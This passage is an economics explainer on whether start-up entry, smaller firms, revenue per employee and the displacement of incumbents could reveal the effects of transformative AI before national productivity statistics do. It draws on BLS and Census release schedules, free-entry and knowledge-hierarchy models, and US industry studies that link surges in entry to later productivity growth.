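# Firm Size and Market Entry as Early Signs of Transformative AI

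## Why look at firms before productivity statistics

Transformative AI is AI that can do most human intellectual work cheaply and at scale, with economic effects comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. Economists have begun to work out its consequences without knowing whether or when it will exist. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, in *Transformative AI and Firms*, assume that it spreads easily and surpasses human intellectual capacities in most domains. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, describe it as a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The phrase refers to millions of systems at least as good as the best human minds, each working 10 to 100 times faster.

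If transformative AI were already raising output, the obvious place to look would be labour productivity, or real (price-adjusted) output per hour worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), calculates US labour productivity by dividing an index of real output by an index of hours worked by everyone, including owners and unpaid family members. Its headline figure covers nonfarm businesses, which make up about 76% of the economy. Firm-level data seldom include hours, so researchers using them mostly measure real revenue per worker instead.

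National productivity statistics respond slowly to a new technology, even one that eventually has a very large effect. Changes among firms might be visible earlier, such as more start-ups, smaller teams, more revenue per employee, and established companies losing market share.

### Why the national figure is slow

Suppose firms producing 2% of national output use AI to raise their output per hour by 30% over three years, while nothing changes elsewhere and everyone's hours stay the same. National output per hour rises by 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.6%, which adds 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. If firms producing 20% of output made the same gain, it would add 2 points a year. The technology works equally well in both cases but has spread further in the second.

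Early users may also get less from AI than they will later. In a chapter that Agrawal and colleagues summarise, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue that a sudden supply of machine genius would at first be underused, because genius is mainly useful for non-routine problems and managers have designed most workflows so that nobody has to solve them. Chatterji and colleagues add that building new workflows takes skilled people away from current production. The statistics count these workers' hours before their work yields any output. Some gains may never appear in the statistics. In another chapter of the same volume, Coyle and Poquiz argue that gross domestic product leaves out free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services.

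Quarterly productivity growth is also volatile. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures published in March 2026 show business-sector output per hour falling at an annual rate of 1.0% in the first quarter of 2025 and rising at a rate of 5.2% in the third. Over the twelve quarters from 2023 to 2025, growth in the same table has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around an average) of about 1.9 points, which can easily hide a small change in the trend. As a rough estimate, if the quarters are independent and the analyst already knows the old trend, the average of *n* quarters has a standard error of 1.9/√*n* points, and a new trend starts to stand out when it differs from the old one by about twice that much. An extra 2 points a year would stand out after four quarters, but an extra 0.2 points would take about 360 quarters, or ninety years. A transformation that had already spread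 through the economy would therefore show up in national productivity within a year or so, and firm data are of most interest before then.

Productivity statistics are also revised after they first appear. The first estimate comes out within 40 days of the end of a quarter, the second about 30 days later and the third about 60 days after the second. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Sources and footnotes for tables*, the third estimate of quarterly growth has differed from the first by between −1.1 and +1.4 points about 80% of the time. For the third quarter of 2026, the first estimate of growth was 3.6% at an annual rate, as Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported on 6 November. A month later, the estimate rose to 4.9% after an upward revision to gross domestic product, according to Mutikani's Reuters report *US third-quarter worker productivity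 revised sharply higher* (2026). The estimate for the last quarter of 2025 fell from 2.8% to 1.8%, the figure in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*.

Growth over a full year is steadier than quarterly growth. For the third quarter of 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated it at 2.1%, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025*, and the second estimate was 2.4%. But the yearly figure is slower to reflect a change, because the newest quarter makes up only a quarter of it.

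Revisions continue after the third estimate. According to the handbook of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, annual revisions to output reach back five years and comprehensive revisions reach back ten. In March 2026 the agency lowered its count of hours for every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 through the third quarter of 2025. This raised its estimate of productivity growth for 2024 more than a year after 2024 had ended.

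Even a large and lasting rise in productivity would not show what caused it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists technology as one of many influences on productivity, along with capital investment, the use of existing capacity, managerial skill and workforce effort.

### Four signals among firms

A hypothetical example from legal translation illustrates each signal. Entry is the start of new firms in an industry, and the entry rate is new firms as a share of all firms. A staff translator enters the market by resigning and opening a bureau where AI drafts every text. Firm size usually means the number of employees. The new bureau has three, while the older ones have thirty. Revenue per employee is a firm's sales divided by its number of employees. The new bureau brings in $1.5 million a year, or $500,000 per employee, while an older bureau with thirty employees and $4.5 million in sales brings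 in $150,000 per employee. Displacement affects incumbents, the firms already established in a market when a technology or a rival arrives. Law firms move their contracts from the older bureau to the new one, and the older bureau shrinks.

These changes can also happen separately. New bureaus might serve customers who could never afford a translator before, so entry would rise without incumbents losing any business. Or incumbents might adopt the same AI, halve their staff and keep all their customers, so firms would get smaller and revenue per employee would double without any new firms entering.

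Official counts of business entry and size depend on whether the agency counts establishments or firms. An establishment is a unit that produces goods or services, usually at one physical location. A firm is a legal business, which may own many establishments. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) counts births by establishment, but groups establishments under a common owner into firms when it sorts them by size. A supermarket chain that opens a branch adds an establishment but not a firm. The agency counted 323,000 establishment births in the first quarter of 2026, including both new companies and new branches of existing ones. These establishments had 949,000 jobs, or about three each.

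Agencies also separate employer businesses, which have paid staff, from nonemployer businesses, which have none. Most American businesses are nonemployers. The Census Bureau (2025) counted 36.4 million businesses of both kinds in 2023, and the Census Bureau (2026) counted 5.58 million firms with between one and 499 employees in the same year. The counts come from different datasets, but firms with 500 or more employees are far too few to account for the difference of about 30 million.

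The distinction matters more for AI than for most technologies. Chatterji and colleagues mention that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has speculated that one person might soon run a billion-dollar company. A founder who uses AI agents instead of staff may never have a payroll, and the count of establishment births comes from payroll records. The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves out most self-employed people and excludes 2.4 million establishments with no employees from its count of gains and losses. So the firms in which AI had replaced the most labour could be missing from one of the main official measures of new business.

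### Three senses of "early"

A signal can be early in three ways. The statistical agency may publish it with a shorter delay. It may measure something that changes before productivity does. Or both measures may have changed by the same date, but the change is easier to distinguish from noise in the signal than in the productivity statistics. Economists reserve the term "leading indicator" for a measure that reliably moves before the thing they want to predict, so a single case of moving first is not enough to qualify.

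The release dates in the table below show whether firm data come out sooner. The table includes business applications, which are requests for an employer identification number. The Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* counts these as a sign of intent to start a business. The annual row refers to the tables in the Census Bureau's *2023 Business Dynamics Statistics Data Available* (2025), which cover start-ups, shutdowns and jobs by firm size and age.

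| US series | Publisher | Example | Delay after the period ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business applications, monthly | Census Bureau | October 2026, out on 12 November 2026 | about two weeks |
| Labour productivity, quarterly, first estimate | Bureau of Labor Statistics | third quarter of 2026, out in early November 2026 | about five weeks |
| Establishment births, quarterly | Bureau of Labor Statistics | first quarter of 2026, out on 28 October 2026 | about seven months |
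| Firm-size tables, annual | Census Bureau | 2023, out on 25 September 2025 | about 21 months |

Among data on firms, only business applications are published sooner than productivity statistics, and an application records only a plan to start a business. Data on establishment deaths come out three quarters later than data on births, because the agency waits to see whether a closure is permanent. The Census Bureau (2026) did not release 2024 revenue and employment figures for employer businesses until 3 September 2026. The 2024 data on nonemployers followed on 29 September (Newsroom America, *Census Bureau Releases 2024 Nonemployer Statistics*, 2026).

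When O'Trakoun (2026) charted applications against establishment births in April 2026 for *Application Accepted*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond note, the applications data ran to the end of February but the births data stopped at the second quarter of 2025. Productivity figures can be delayed too. The release for the third quarter of 2025 came out two months late, on 8 January 2026, after a 43-day government shutdown (*Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds*). Even then, it came a hundred days after the quarter ended, less than half the normal wait for establishment births.

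Firm data is therefore worth using only if firms change before the national figure does, or if the change is easier to see among them. The second is easier to show. If legal translation makes up 0.1% of national output, and its output per hour triples while hours stay the same, national output per hour rises by only 0.2%. That is too small to notice nationally, but the change would be obvious in the industry's own figures. Those figures would be useful even if they arrived a year and a half later, because they could help explain a rise in national productivity that was puzzling at the time. However, an analyst who searches hundreds of industries for a surge will find a few by luck. It is safer to choose the industries beforehand, for example by AI exposure, which is the share of an industry's tasks that AI can do or that people use it for.

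The claim that firm data change before productivity statistics depends on the order of events. A founder decides to start, registers the business, perhaps hires, finds customers and eventually takes some of them from incumbents. The new methods account for enough output to shift a national average only after many founders have done this. Entry and the size at which new firms start come near the beginning of that sequence. High revenue per employee and the displacement of incumbents come later, when the new firms are already producing more per hour, so they can make a productivity gain easier to see but are unlikely to give advance notice of it.

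### Why founders might move first

Productivity statistics measure output that already exists, whereas founders spend money now to earn income in later years. If a founder needs $100,000 to open a business and expects profits of $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000 over three years, after which it closes, the total is only $90,000 and the business isn't worth starting. If the founder then comes to believe that better AI will raise the third year's profit to $70,000, the total becomes $120,000. Ignoring interest, the business is now worth starting today, even though that AI does not yet exist and current output has not changed. Entry could therefore rise a year or more before productivity does.

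New firms also have no old routines to change. Chatterji and colleagues describe a firm as a network of steps that turns inputs into a finished product, with each step feeding later ones. The more steps a firm has, the harder they are to rearrange. Adding AI to one step of an existing process can help, but mostly near the end, where fewer bottlenecks remain downstream. For example, an insurer whose AI assesses claims in seconds gains little if a committee still meets weekly to approve payments, whereas a new insurer can design its process without the committee. This difficulty in reorganising gives entrants an opening, and is a reason to expect young firms to make full use of a technology first, even when incumbents can buy the same software.

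The same paper also gives a counterargument, which is that adopting transformative AI might require computing power and close relations with the companies that supply the models, and large organisations have more of both. Athey and Morton, whose chapter Agrawal and colleagues also summarise, expect high fixed costs and advantages in data to push AI markets towards concentration. If the same holds for the wider economy, AI could transform it with very little entry, so a flat entry rate would not be reassuring. Chatterji and colleagues observe that whatever a solo founder builds is likely to face competitors with the same nearly free intelligence. People who expect to be copied within months have less reason to start a firm.

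None of this is evidence yet. Chatterji and colleagues offer a research agenda that takes transformative AI as given, and Chatterji was chief economist of OpenAI when it appeared, though the company did not support the work. The argument from expectations also has a weakness, since founders who overrate AI will start firms as readily as founders who judge it correctly. A rise in entry is therefore mainly evidence of what founders believe, and how much we can learn from it about the technology depends on how well informed they are. Some will be following a fashion, but a translator who has worked with these tools every day for two years probably knows more about their effect on translation than anyone could learn from the national accounts.

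## What powerful AI should do to the number and size of firms

In economic theory, whether AI makes firms smaller and more numerous depends on which costs it reduces and on whether new and established firms can use it equally well. In a simple model that separates the main effects, either the number of firms or measured productivity can double without changing the other.

### A model with free entry

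In the standard model, monopolistic competition, many firms sell similar but not identical products, so each can raise its price a little without losing all its customers. Anyone can start a firm, and founders keep entering until a new firm would make no profit. *EconGym* (2025), a testbed for simulated economies, includes monopolistic competition as one of its four standard market types.

Let *f* be fixed labour, the workers a firm needs however little it sells, such as those who handle its accounts and contracts. Let φ be output per production worker, so a firm making *q* units needs *f* + *q*/φ workers. Let σ be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily customers switch between firms. If one firm raises its price by 1%, it loses about σ% of its sales volume.

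At a wage *w*, each unit costs *w*/φ to make, and the most profitable price is σ/(σ − 1) times that cost. After paying its production workers, the firm has a fraction 1/σ of its revenue left. Founders keep entering until this margin only just covers the overhead, *wf*, so revenue per firm is σ*wf*. With no profit left over, all the revenue goes to wages. Dividing it by *w* gives the number of workers, and an economy with *L* workers has room for *L*/(σ*f*) firms:

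- workers per firm = σ*f*
- number of firms = *L*/(σ*f*)
- output per worker = φ(σ − 1)/σ

The last formula holds because (σ − 1)*f* of the σ*f* workers make the product, and each makes φ units.

Suppose an economy has a million workers, and each firm needs 10 workers for overhead. A production worker makes 100 units a year, and σ is 5. Each firm then has 50 workers, 40 of them in production. At a wage of $80,000, a unit costs $800 in production wages and sells for $1,000, so the firm's 4,000 units bring in $4 million, which equals its wage bill.

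| Case | *f* | φ | σ | Workers per firm | Number of firms | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 100 | 5 | 50 | 20,000 | 80 |
| Fixed labour halves | 5 | 100 | 5 | 25 | 40,000 | 80 |
| Production workers make twice as much | 10 | 200 | 5 | 50 | 20,000 | 160 |
| Customers switch more readily | 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 90 |

If AI halves the fixed labour each firm needs, the number of firms doubles and their size halves. Measured productivity stays the same because the workers released from overhead go to new firms with overhead of their own, so a fifth of the workforce still does overhead work. Customers gain from having twice as many products to choose from, but counting units produced doesn't capture that gain.

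If AI instead doubles the output of each production worker, productivity doubles but the number and size of firms do not change. If wages stay the same, the price falls to $500 and revenue per worker stays at $80,000, so the gain appears only after adjusting revenue for the lower price. A rise in entry is therefore a sign of cheaper overhead, and it predicts higher productivity only if the same technology also improves production.

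The last row describes a change in customers. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) suggests that AI agents shopping for people could have lower search costs and better information about products, which can intensify competition. Margins would then shrink, and a firm would need more sales to cover the same overhead. The chapter also cites experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, which would instead raise margins and leave room for more firms.

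The result for φ applies to the whole economy, where the number of workers is fixed. A single industry can draw workers and spending from others. If customers spend $80 million on translation and each bureau needs $4 million to break even, there is room for 20 bureaus. If AI then halves the price and customers buy three times as much, spending rises to $120 million and there is room for 30. So when AI improves production in an industry, the number of firms can rise if customers respond strongly to lower prices, and fall if they do not.

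The model compares long-run positions, so it needs an extra assumption to describe the entry rate. Suppose 10% of firms close each year. An economy with 20,000 firms then needs 2,000 new firms a year to stay the same size. If it grows by 4,000 firms a year until it reaches 40,000, it adds 6,000 new firms in the first year, or 30% of the starting number. At 40,000, it needs 4,000 new firms a year to replace closures, which is again 10%. A lasting fall in the cost of starting a firm therefore raises the entry rate only temporarily, and a later decline in the rate does not mean the effect has reversed.

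These results assume that all firms are identical, everyone who wants a job has one, and labour is the only cost.

### When firms buy computing instead of hiring

Suppose each firm replaces its ten overhead workers with AI that costs the same $800,000 a year, and supplying that AI takes ten people at a computing company. The economy can still support 20,000 of the original firms, each with revenue of $4 million. But their size has fallen by 20% to 40 employees, and their revenue per employee has risen from $80,000 to $100,000, although nobody is more productive.

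Value added is a better guide here. It is a firm's revenue minus what it pays other firms for the goods and services it uses in production. After the computing bill, each firm has $3.2 million of value added, which is still $80,000 per employee.

If cheaper computing then cuts the bill to $400,000, break-even revenue halves to $2 million. Each firm has 20 employees and the economy has room for 40,000 firms, the same as when fixed labour halved.

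AI might also take over production. The original firm spends $3.2 million a year on production workers. If AI does nine-tenths of their work at the same cost, the firm has four employees and revenue of $1 million per employee, but its total revenue, its prices and its value added per employee don't change. A very small headcount, such as those reported for some AI-native firms (firms whose product or service depends on AI), therefore shows that a firm has replaced employees with something else, but not that it produces more from the same resources.

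### Cheaper expertise and cheaper contracting

There is reason to expect AI to reduce fixed labour in particular. Starting a firm has traditionally required expertise in software, marketing, law and operations. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) treats this expertise as a fixed cost that burdens start-ups most, so generative AI should lower barriers more for small firms than for large incumbents. The paper predicts more entry in places with better access to generative AI, especially by small firms and first-time founders. In the free-entry model, these lower barriers correspond to a smaller minimum viable size, the revenue at which a firm breaks even.

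AI could also make it cheaper to buy work from other firms. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because using markets has costs, such as finding a supplier, agreeing terms and checking the work. A firm does a job itself when those costs are higher than the cost of managing it internally. Suppose a bureau can have a text typeset by its own staff for $90, or pay a freelancer $70 and spend another $30 on finding the freelancer and checking the result. The freelancer would cost $100 in total, so the bureau uses its own staff. If an AI agent cuts the $30 to $10, the freelancer becomes cheaper, at $80.

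*Going Headless?* (2026) applies this reasoning to companies that sell complete AI products for a single field, such as law or accounting. Customers have always been able to assemble such a product from separate suppliers, but connecting the parts and handling errors usually cost more than the premium for a finished product. Agents that can do the assembly would make it cheaper than buying the finished product, and customers would then pay mainly for the parts that are still hard for agents to connect.

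Two related papers give reasons large firms might not break up so easily. According to *The Headless Firm* (2026), governance requirements and the cost of leaving a firm's central record-keeping systems can keep much of its work in-house even after contracting becomes cheap. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) adds that someone has to take responsibility for the result. A law firm may be able to have a contract translated by five suppliers for less than one agency charges, yet prefer the agency because it takes responsibility for the whole text.

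Outsourcing also affects the statistics directly. If the bureau's typesetter becomes a freelancer, there is one more business and the bureau is smaller, but the same people are doing the same work. Their combined value added is unchanged, but their combined revenue is higher because the typesetting is counted twice, once when the customer pays the bureau and again when the bureau pays the typesetter.

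AI may also reduce the cost of managing work internally. If AI cut the cost of a bureau's in-house typesetting from $90 to $60, and a freelancer cost $80 in total, the bureau would keep the work in-house. Under Coase's argument, firms should therefore get smaller only if AI cuts the cost of contracting by more than it cuts the cost of management.

### Knowledge hierarchies

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) makes a more detailed prediction. In its model, firms exist to make good use of experts' time. People differ in knowledge, *z*, which is the fraction of problems they can solve alone. Less knowledgeable people become workers, who attempt each problem first, and more knowledgeable people become solvers, who help with the problems the workers can't solve.

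Each request for help takes a fraction *h* of a solver's time, so one solver can support 1/(*h*(1 − *z*)) workers. If *h* is one half, a solver can support two workers who solve nothing alone, or eight who solve three-quarters of their problems. A firm in this model consists of one solver and as many workers as that solver can support.

Ide and Talamàs then add a plentiful supply of AI agents that all have the same knowledge. Basic AI, which has the knowledge of a human worker, makes routine work cheap and so raises the demand for solvers. The most knowledgeable solvers switch to supervising AI, and the best human workers become solvers for the remaining human workers. Firms become smaller and less productive. Advanced AI, which has the knowledge of a human solver, makes expert help cheap, and the least knowledgeable solvers go back to routine work. These former solvers need less help than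 other workers, so each solver can support more of them, and firms become larger and more productive.

In their numerical example, 100 million people have knowledge spread evenly between 0 and 1, and *h* is one half. Basic AI can solve 42.5% of problems and advanced AI 85%. The table's first row gives their count of firms, and the other rows come from solving their equations with the same values. Output is measured in completed tasks.

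| | Before AI | Basic AI | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 23.6 million | 46.7 million | 29.3 million |
| Average output per firm | 2.9 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| Output of the largest firm | 8.5 | 3.5 | 13.3 |
| People per firm | 4.2 | 1.9 | 3.4 |

Ide and Talamàs measure a firm's size by its output, whereas payroll data measure it by the number of employees. Advanced AI raises average output per firm by about 60%, but the number of people per firm falls from 4.2 to 3.4 because AI agents fill some positions. With basic AI, about 30 million of the 46.7 million firms consist of one person supervising AI agents. With advanced AI, even the largest firms consist of one person supervising about 13 agents. Ide and Talamàs call this "scale without mass", a term from earlier work on companies with large market shares and few employees.

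The number of firms roughly doubles with basic AI but is much closer to its original level with advanced AI. If AI progressed from basic to advanced, the number would rise and then fall, so a decline could mean that AI was improving. The same AI might also have opposite effects in two countries, because a system that counts as basic where people are highly knowledgeable may count as advanced elsewhere.

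The results also depend on AI being able to work by itself. AI that can only give advice never produces firms with scale but no mass. If it has a worker's knowledge, its advice makes the smallest firms smaller and the largest firms larger.

The model leaves out fixed costs, the main influence on firm size in the free-entry model, and allows firms at most two levels. It also assumes that the most knowledgeable people can still solve problems that AI cannot. Transformative AI would nearly match or surpass these people, so the advanced case is more relevant than the other case, but it is not a forecast.

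### Advantages of scale

In the free-entry model every firm has the same technology. If only one firm has better AI, it can grow very large, because small differences in technology lead to large differences in size when customers switch easily. If its production workers each produce 10% more output than a rival's, it can charge proportionately less, and with σ at 5 its revenue is 1.1⁴, or about 1.46, times the rival's. If they produce twice as much, its revenue is 16 times the rival's.

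Large firms have several ways to gain such an advantage. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that if every firm can use the same AI, a firm's advantage may come from its internal data and the model it trains on them. Training is a fixed cost, so a $10 million training run costs $1 per customer for a firm with ten million customers and $100 per customer for a firm with 100,000. A large firm can also sell a new AI service to its existing customers, while an entrant must find its own. Hadfield and Koh consider the possibility that AI leads to a few very large firms operating across many industries, because data and falling marginal costs favour scale and AI makes internal coordination cheaper.

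*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) also predicts larger firms and more concentrated industries, but for a different reason. It starts from Friedrich Hayek's argument that people on the spot should make decisions, because much of what they know is impossible to pass on. For example, a café manager has more reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes if the manager, rather than the chain, owns the café, because an owner would still benefit from that knowledge after falling out with the chain.

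AI could weaken this case for local ownership by turning the manager's knowledge into data that headquarters can use, and by letting headquarters process far more of it. Central ownership would still have the advantage of coordination. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig represent this advantage with λ, the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs all the cafés together. α is the fraction of that effort's value, excluding the coordination gain, that the manager could obtain alone. Central ownership is certain to be more efficient if λ > 1 + 3α. If α is 0.1, a coordination gain of more than 30% is enough.

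In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the chapter, Goldfarb agrees that the framework rightly draws attention to this possibility. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss conditions that could favour decentralisation. If they are right about the main effect, it would appear in counts of firms but not of establishments. For example, ten cafés with ten owners are ten firms, but if a chain buys them all, they become one firm with ten establishments.

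Some of these advantages may belong only to the companies that develop AI. Chatterji and colleagues describe transformative AI as turning scarce, expensive talent into something with a high fixed cost and almost no cost per additional use. If developers pay the fixed cost and rent their models to everyone, there may be very few developers and many small firms using their models. The small firms would depend on the prices the developers charge.

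### The cost of reorganising

In the free-entry model, incumbents lose money if only new firms have the lower overhead. Suppose entrants need five overhead workers while incumbents still need ten. Entry continues until each firm's revenue falls to $2 million, where an entrant breaks even. An incumbent with the same revenue has a margin of $400,000 to cover overhead of $800,000, so it loses $400,000 a year.

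Once the entrants have arrived, reorganising would only bring the incumbent back to zero profit, so it could not recover even a small one-off cost of reorganising. If it reorganises before they arrive, it still has revenue of $4 million and earns an extra $400,000 a year until they do. In this model, displacement therefore depends on whether incumbents can reorganise before entrants arrive. In practice, loyal customers or a well-known brand would give incumbents more time.

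Reorganisation may also make incumbents look worse before they improve. Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, suggests that firms may be on the falling part of a "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity drops after firms adopt a major technology and rises later. He notes that tasks done without AI may take longer if a firm has not adapted its workflows. An incumbent with falling revenue per employee may therefore be losing to entrants, or may be partway through a successful change.

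Chatterji and colleagues do not predict whether entrants or large firms will benefit more. They say start-ups might need less capital, which could let investors back more of them. But if a few companies control the supply of transformative AI, they could raise costs for every firm that uses it, while AI that helps buyers compare prices could reduce what those firms charge. Firms facing both would have little margin to cover overhead. They also suggest that AI agents might build up organisational know-how much faster than people do, which would shorten the years incumbents normally have to adapt.

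Established theories of the firm do not resolve the question either, because Chatterji and colleagues expect AI to change the conditions those theories depend on. For example, firms often keep work in-house to protect their ideas, but that reason would disappear if AI could work out any competitor's methods. At the extreme, an AI able to plan the whole economy could make firms obsolete, and counting them would then be meaningless.

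### Predictions for the four signals

The table shows how each signal should change in three cases. "No AI effect" means that firms change only for other reasons, such as interest rates or the business cycle. "Ordinary diffusion" means that AI spreads as earlier business software did, with useful but limited gains. For transformative AI, some cells give two opposite predictions because the outcome depends on whether cheaper overhead or the advantages of scale matter more. The last column shows where different cases lead to the same prediction.

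| Signal | No AI effect | Ordinary diffusion | Transformative AI | Where cases overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry rate | Follows the business cycle, with no link to AI exposure | Rises for some years in exposed industries | Rises sharply in most industries, or stays flat or falls if scale wins | A flat rate fits no effect and transformative AI; a rise in exposed industries fits both AI cases |
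| Employees per firm | Continues its earlier trend | Falls somewhat in exposed industries | Falls sharply, or rises if a few firms absorb the rest | A moderate fall fits both AI cases |
| Revenue per employee | Rises with prices and wages | Rises somewhat more in exposed industries, partly because firms buy AI instead of hiring | Rises several-fold where AI does most of the work | A small rise fits no effect and ordinary diffusion |
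| Displacement of incumbents | Usual turnover | Slow, mainly among firms that fail to reorganise | Fast, or very little if incumbents adopt AI first | Stable market shares fit all three cases |

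## How long after a rise in entry productivity has grown

In past US data, productivity growth has tended to rise about six years after entry rose, often with a dip in between. The six-year figure comes mainly from one study of US industries, which tested an older account of how markets for new products develop.

### From a surge of entry to a shakeout

In 1982 the economists Michael Gort and Steven Klepper published a study of how many firms made each of 46 new products over the decades, including electric shavers and windshield wipers. They found a common sequence in which an innovation first creates a market with a handful of sellers. Many firms then enter and try different designs and methods, since nobody yet knows which will work. Eventually, in a shakeout, unsuccessful firms close and successful ones grow.

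Agarwal (1998), in *Evolutionary trends of industry variables*, attributes the turn to a change in who has the useful knowledge. At first, much of it lies outside existing firms, and outsiders can use it to enter. As incumbents gain experience, they come to know more than outsiders, so entry slows and inefficient firms leave.

The sequence can take a long time, and its timing varies widely. Agarwal and Gort (1996), in *The Evolution of Markets and Entry, Exit and Survival of Firms*, followed 25 products and found that rapid entry lasted about 19 years on average. Each year in that period, new firms equalled 21% of existing ones, and 5% of firms left. In the shakeout, the entry rate was 5% and the exit rate was 11%. Of the 33 products that Agarwal studied, 26 had a clear peak in the number of firms, which came 5 to 53 years after the product's launch, with a median of 25.

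These studies counted firms but did not measure their productivity. An example shows why a shakeout should raise productivity. Suppose 100 translators each produce 100 pages a month, and 40 of them join new bureaus that use AI in different ways. Half of these bureaus find a good method, and their 20 translators produce 160 pages each. The other half choose a bad method, and their 20 translators produce 20 pages each. The industry's average falls from 100 pages to 96, and productivity dispersion (the spread in productivity among firms in the same industry) rises.

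The failed bureaus then close. Their 20 translators and another 20 from the older bureaus move to the successful new ones. Now 60 people produce 160 pages each and 40 produce 100 each, for an average of 136, although no bureau has improved its method since the first stage. Economists call this reallocation, the movement of workers and sales from less productive firms to more productive ones.

### The timing in American industries

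In *Innovation, Productivity Dispersion, and Productivity Growth*, Foster, Grim and colleagues (2021) looked for this pattern in Census Bureau records of nearly all US private employer businesses. They measured productivity as real revenue per worker, and dispersion as the productivity gap between firms at the 75th and 25th percentiles of each industry. To smooth out the business cycle, they averaged the data over three-year periods starting with 1997–99, except for the last period, 2012–13. Their entry rates went back to 1991. They had 1,541 observations, each covering one industry in one period.

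Their equation can be written as

outcome = industry effect + period effect + *b*₁ × (entry one period earlier) + *b*₂ × (entry two periods earlier) + error

where the outcome is either dispersion or productivity growth. The industry effect removes lasting differences between industries, such as restaurants always having more start-ups than railways. The period effect removes whatever happens to all industries at once, such as a recession. The coefficients *b*₁ and *b*₂ then show what followed when an industry had more entry than was usual for that industry and that period. Foster and colleagues estimated them separately for high-tech industries, which employ many scientists and engineers, and for all others. Standard errors are in parentheses.

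| Outcome | Years after the surge began | High-tech | Other industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity dispersion | 4 to 6 | +0.93 (0.46) | +0.56 (0.19) |
| Productivity dispersion | 7 to 9 | −0.79 (0.49) | −0.08 (0.17) |
| Productivity growth | 4 to 6 | −0.52 (0.37) | −0.79 (0.15) |
| Productivity growth | 7 to 9 | +1.14 (0.39) | +0.87 (0.14) |

The surge occupies years 1 to 3, so "one period later" means years 4 to 6 and "two periods later" means years 7 to 9. If a high-tech industry's entry rate averages 9% instead of 8% during the surge, its annual productivity growth is about half a percentage point lower in years 4 to 6 and 1.14 points higher in years 7 to 9. The half-point dip is not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it. The later gain is significant, but its 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.4 to 1.9 points.

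The effect on dispersion is small. A coefficient of 0.93 means that one extra point of entry raises the productivity ratio between the more and the less productive firm by about 0.9%. If the more productive firm had earned 2.40 times as much per worker, it would now earn 2.42 times as much.

The growth effects over all six years add up to less than the final period alone suggests. In high-tech industries, three years at −0.52 and three at +1.14 leave productivity about 1.9% higher. In other industries the total is only 0.2%, so the later growth little more than offsets the earlier dip. There may be further gains after year 9, but the equation doesn't cover those years.

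The period effect also limits what we can infer about the whole economy. The coefficients compare industries with one another, and productivity later grew faster in industries with an unusual rise in entry than in other industries. When entry rises almost everywhere at once, the equation attributes the shared part of any later growth to the period. Using these estimates to forecast national productivity therefore assumes that a general rise in entry affects productivity in the same way as a rise in one industry.

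Foster and colleagues used entry as a proxy for innovation, but entry can rise for other reasons, such as more people wanting to be their own boss. The order of events is also uncertain. An innovation may begin inside an incumbent whose employees then leave to start their own firms, so some of the experimenting may happen before entry rises.

### The 1990s and the years after

The American technology boom of the 1990s is the best-known example of the sequence. John Haltiwanger, one of the study's co-authors, helped the Census Bureau set up its statistics on new businesses. In Michigan Public's *America's startup boom is still going strong* (2024), he recalls that start-ups surged in the early 1990s and productivity growth rose later. He therefore calls start-up booms a "leading indicator".

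The data fit that account only loosely. In high-tech industries, entry, dispersion and productivity growth all rose during the 1990s. But the share of high-tech workers employed by start-ups peaked in 1999–2001, when productivity growth was already near its peak. Growth then fell sharply after 2000, whereas with a six-year lag it should have been strongest in the mid-2000s. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that the timing does not exactly match their estimates. Using a formula that splits productivity growth among groups of firms, they also find that reallocation contributed a good deal to the surge of the late 1990s.

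The theory fits the years after 2000 less well. Entry and productivity growth both fell in high-tech industries, as they would if innovation had slowed. Less experimentation should also have narrowed the spread in productivity between firms, but the spread widened even faster than before.

Earlier work by Haltiwanger, Ryan Decker and others offers a possible explanation. They found that productive firms had become less likely to expand than in earlier decades, and unproductive ones less likely to shrink or close. If something prevents workers from moving to better firms, the productivity gap between firms can widen without any new experiments. A rise in dispersion could therefore mean either that founders are trying out a new technology or that reallocation has stalled, which have opposite implications for future productivity. Rising entry at the same time would be evidence for the first.

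### A second test in manufacturing

Cunningham, Pabilonia and colleagues, in *Chaos Before Order*, repeated the analysis for 86 US manufacturing industries between 1997 and 2017, 16 of which they counted as high-tech. They used two-year periods and followed each surge for three periods instead of two. They also used better measures of productivity: output per hour for labour productivity, and total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs combined, including equipment, energy and materials.

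The table gives their estimates for high-tech manufacturing. Each figure is the change in annual productivity growth, in percentage points, after a one-point rise in the entry rate during years 1 and 2.

| Measure of entry | Measure of productivity | Years 3–4 | Years 5–6 | Years 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New establishments | Total factor | −0.66 | +0.58 | +0.79 |
| New establishments | Labour | −1.14 | +1.10 | +1.24 |
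| New firms | Total factor | −0.13 | +0.23 | +0.90 |
| New firms | Labour | −0.47 | +0.65 | +1.23 |

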